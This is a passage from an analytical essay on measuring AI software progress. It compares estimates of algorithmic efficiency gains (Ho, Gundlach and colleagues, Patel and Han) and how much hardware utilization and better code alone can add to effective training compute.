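Engineering gains look much more important when measured from an older baseline. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware had become 707 times as fast since 2019. Whitfill estimates that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. That leaves a 17- to 26-fold speedup from running the operations faster, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention.

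Part of Whitfill's factor of 707 is headroom that later chips created. A program that uses 32-bit numbers leaves an H100's fastest circuits idle, but those circuits did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2, so OpenAI did not necessarily waste 95% of its computing in 2019. Multiplying the full factor by the improvement in hardware since 2019 would count that headroom twice.

Further gains are becoming expensive. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1% improvement in the speedrun cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. If that price held, doubling the speed again would take about 70 such improvements and cost about $174,000. In METR's preliminary tests, AI agents were better value than people only for budgets of at most $3,000.

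### Two accounts of software progress

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. A faster kernel does not count under this definition, because it does the same operations in less time. Ho's best guess is a 10-fold improvement per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

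That is much faster than the earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. The new guess also covers post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

Ho finds the high rate puzzling because, at 10-fold a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as developers use more compute.

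Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They trained small transformers with and without several later refinements, and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The refinements helped by roughly the same factor at every size they tried. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives:

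352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two changes produce 88% of the doublings, and both become more valuable with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains may overestimate total progress even if they handle utilization correctly. When Gundlach and colleagues tested each change separately in these experiments, the gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. Patel and Han (2026) found a similar gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compared public training methods and text datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7, which multiply to 44. Changing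 both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

### Progress from better code alone

If a developer improved only its code and kept the same chips, algorithms and data, raising utilization from 40% to 100% would multiply its effective compute by 2.5. That equals about five months of software progress at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year, or eleven months at the older rate of 2.8-fold. Reaching MegaScale's 55% is more realistic and would equal about two to four months of progress. Using numbers with fewer bits could add more, until the loss of precision starts to harm the model.

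Further progress on fixed hardware would have to come from new algorithms and data. If Ho's best guess is right and does not depend on growing compute, a developer could keep improving quickly without new chips. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest slower progress, since most of the gains they could explain became large only because developers kept using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8. Even that rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to transformers.

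The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A developer that already uses the best design cannot expect the 63% rate to continue unless it keeps scaling up.

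I would not treat the slower pace as a firm limit, though.

Ho notes that it rests on extrapolating trends from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Models also improved in the year before Ho's post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by changes that depend on scale.

Measuring only the rise in utilization also understates what performance engineering contributes. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on models and systems, including FlashAttention, matters mainly because it lets developers use more compute. Larger models otherwise run out of memory or spend too long moving data between chips. Byrnes gives the example of long inputs, which would have required so much memory that the original transformer's utilization would have dropped close to zero. A company at 40% utilization can gain at most a factor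 of 2.5 from better code, but it could lose far more by moving to a much larger cluster with its old code.
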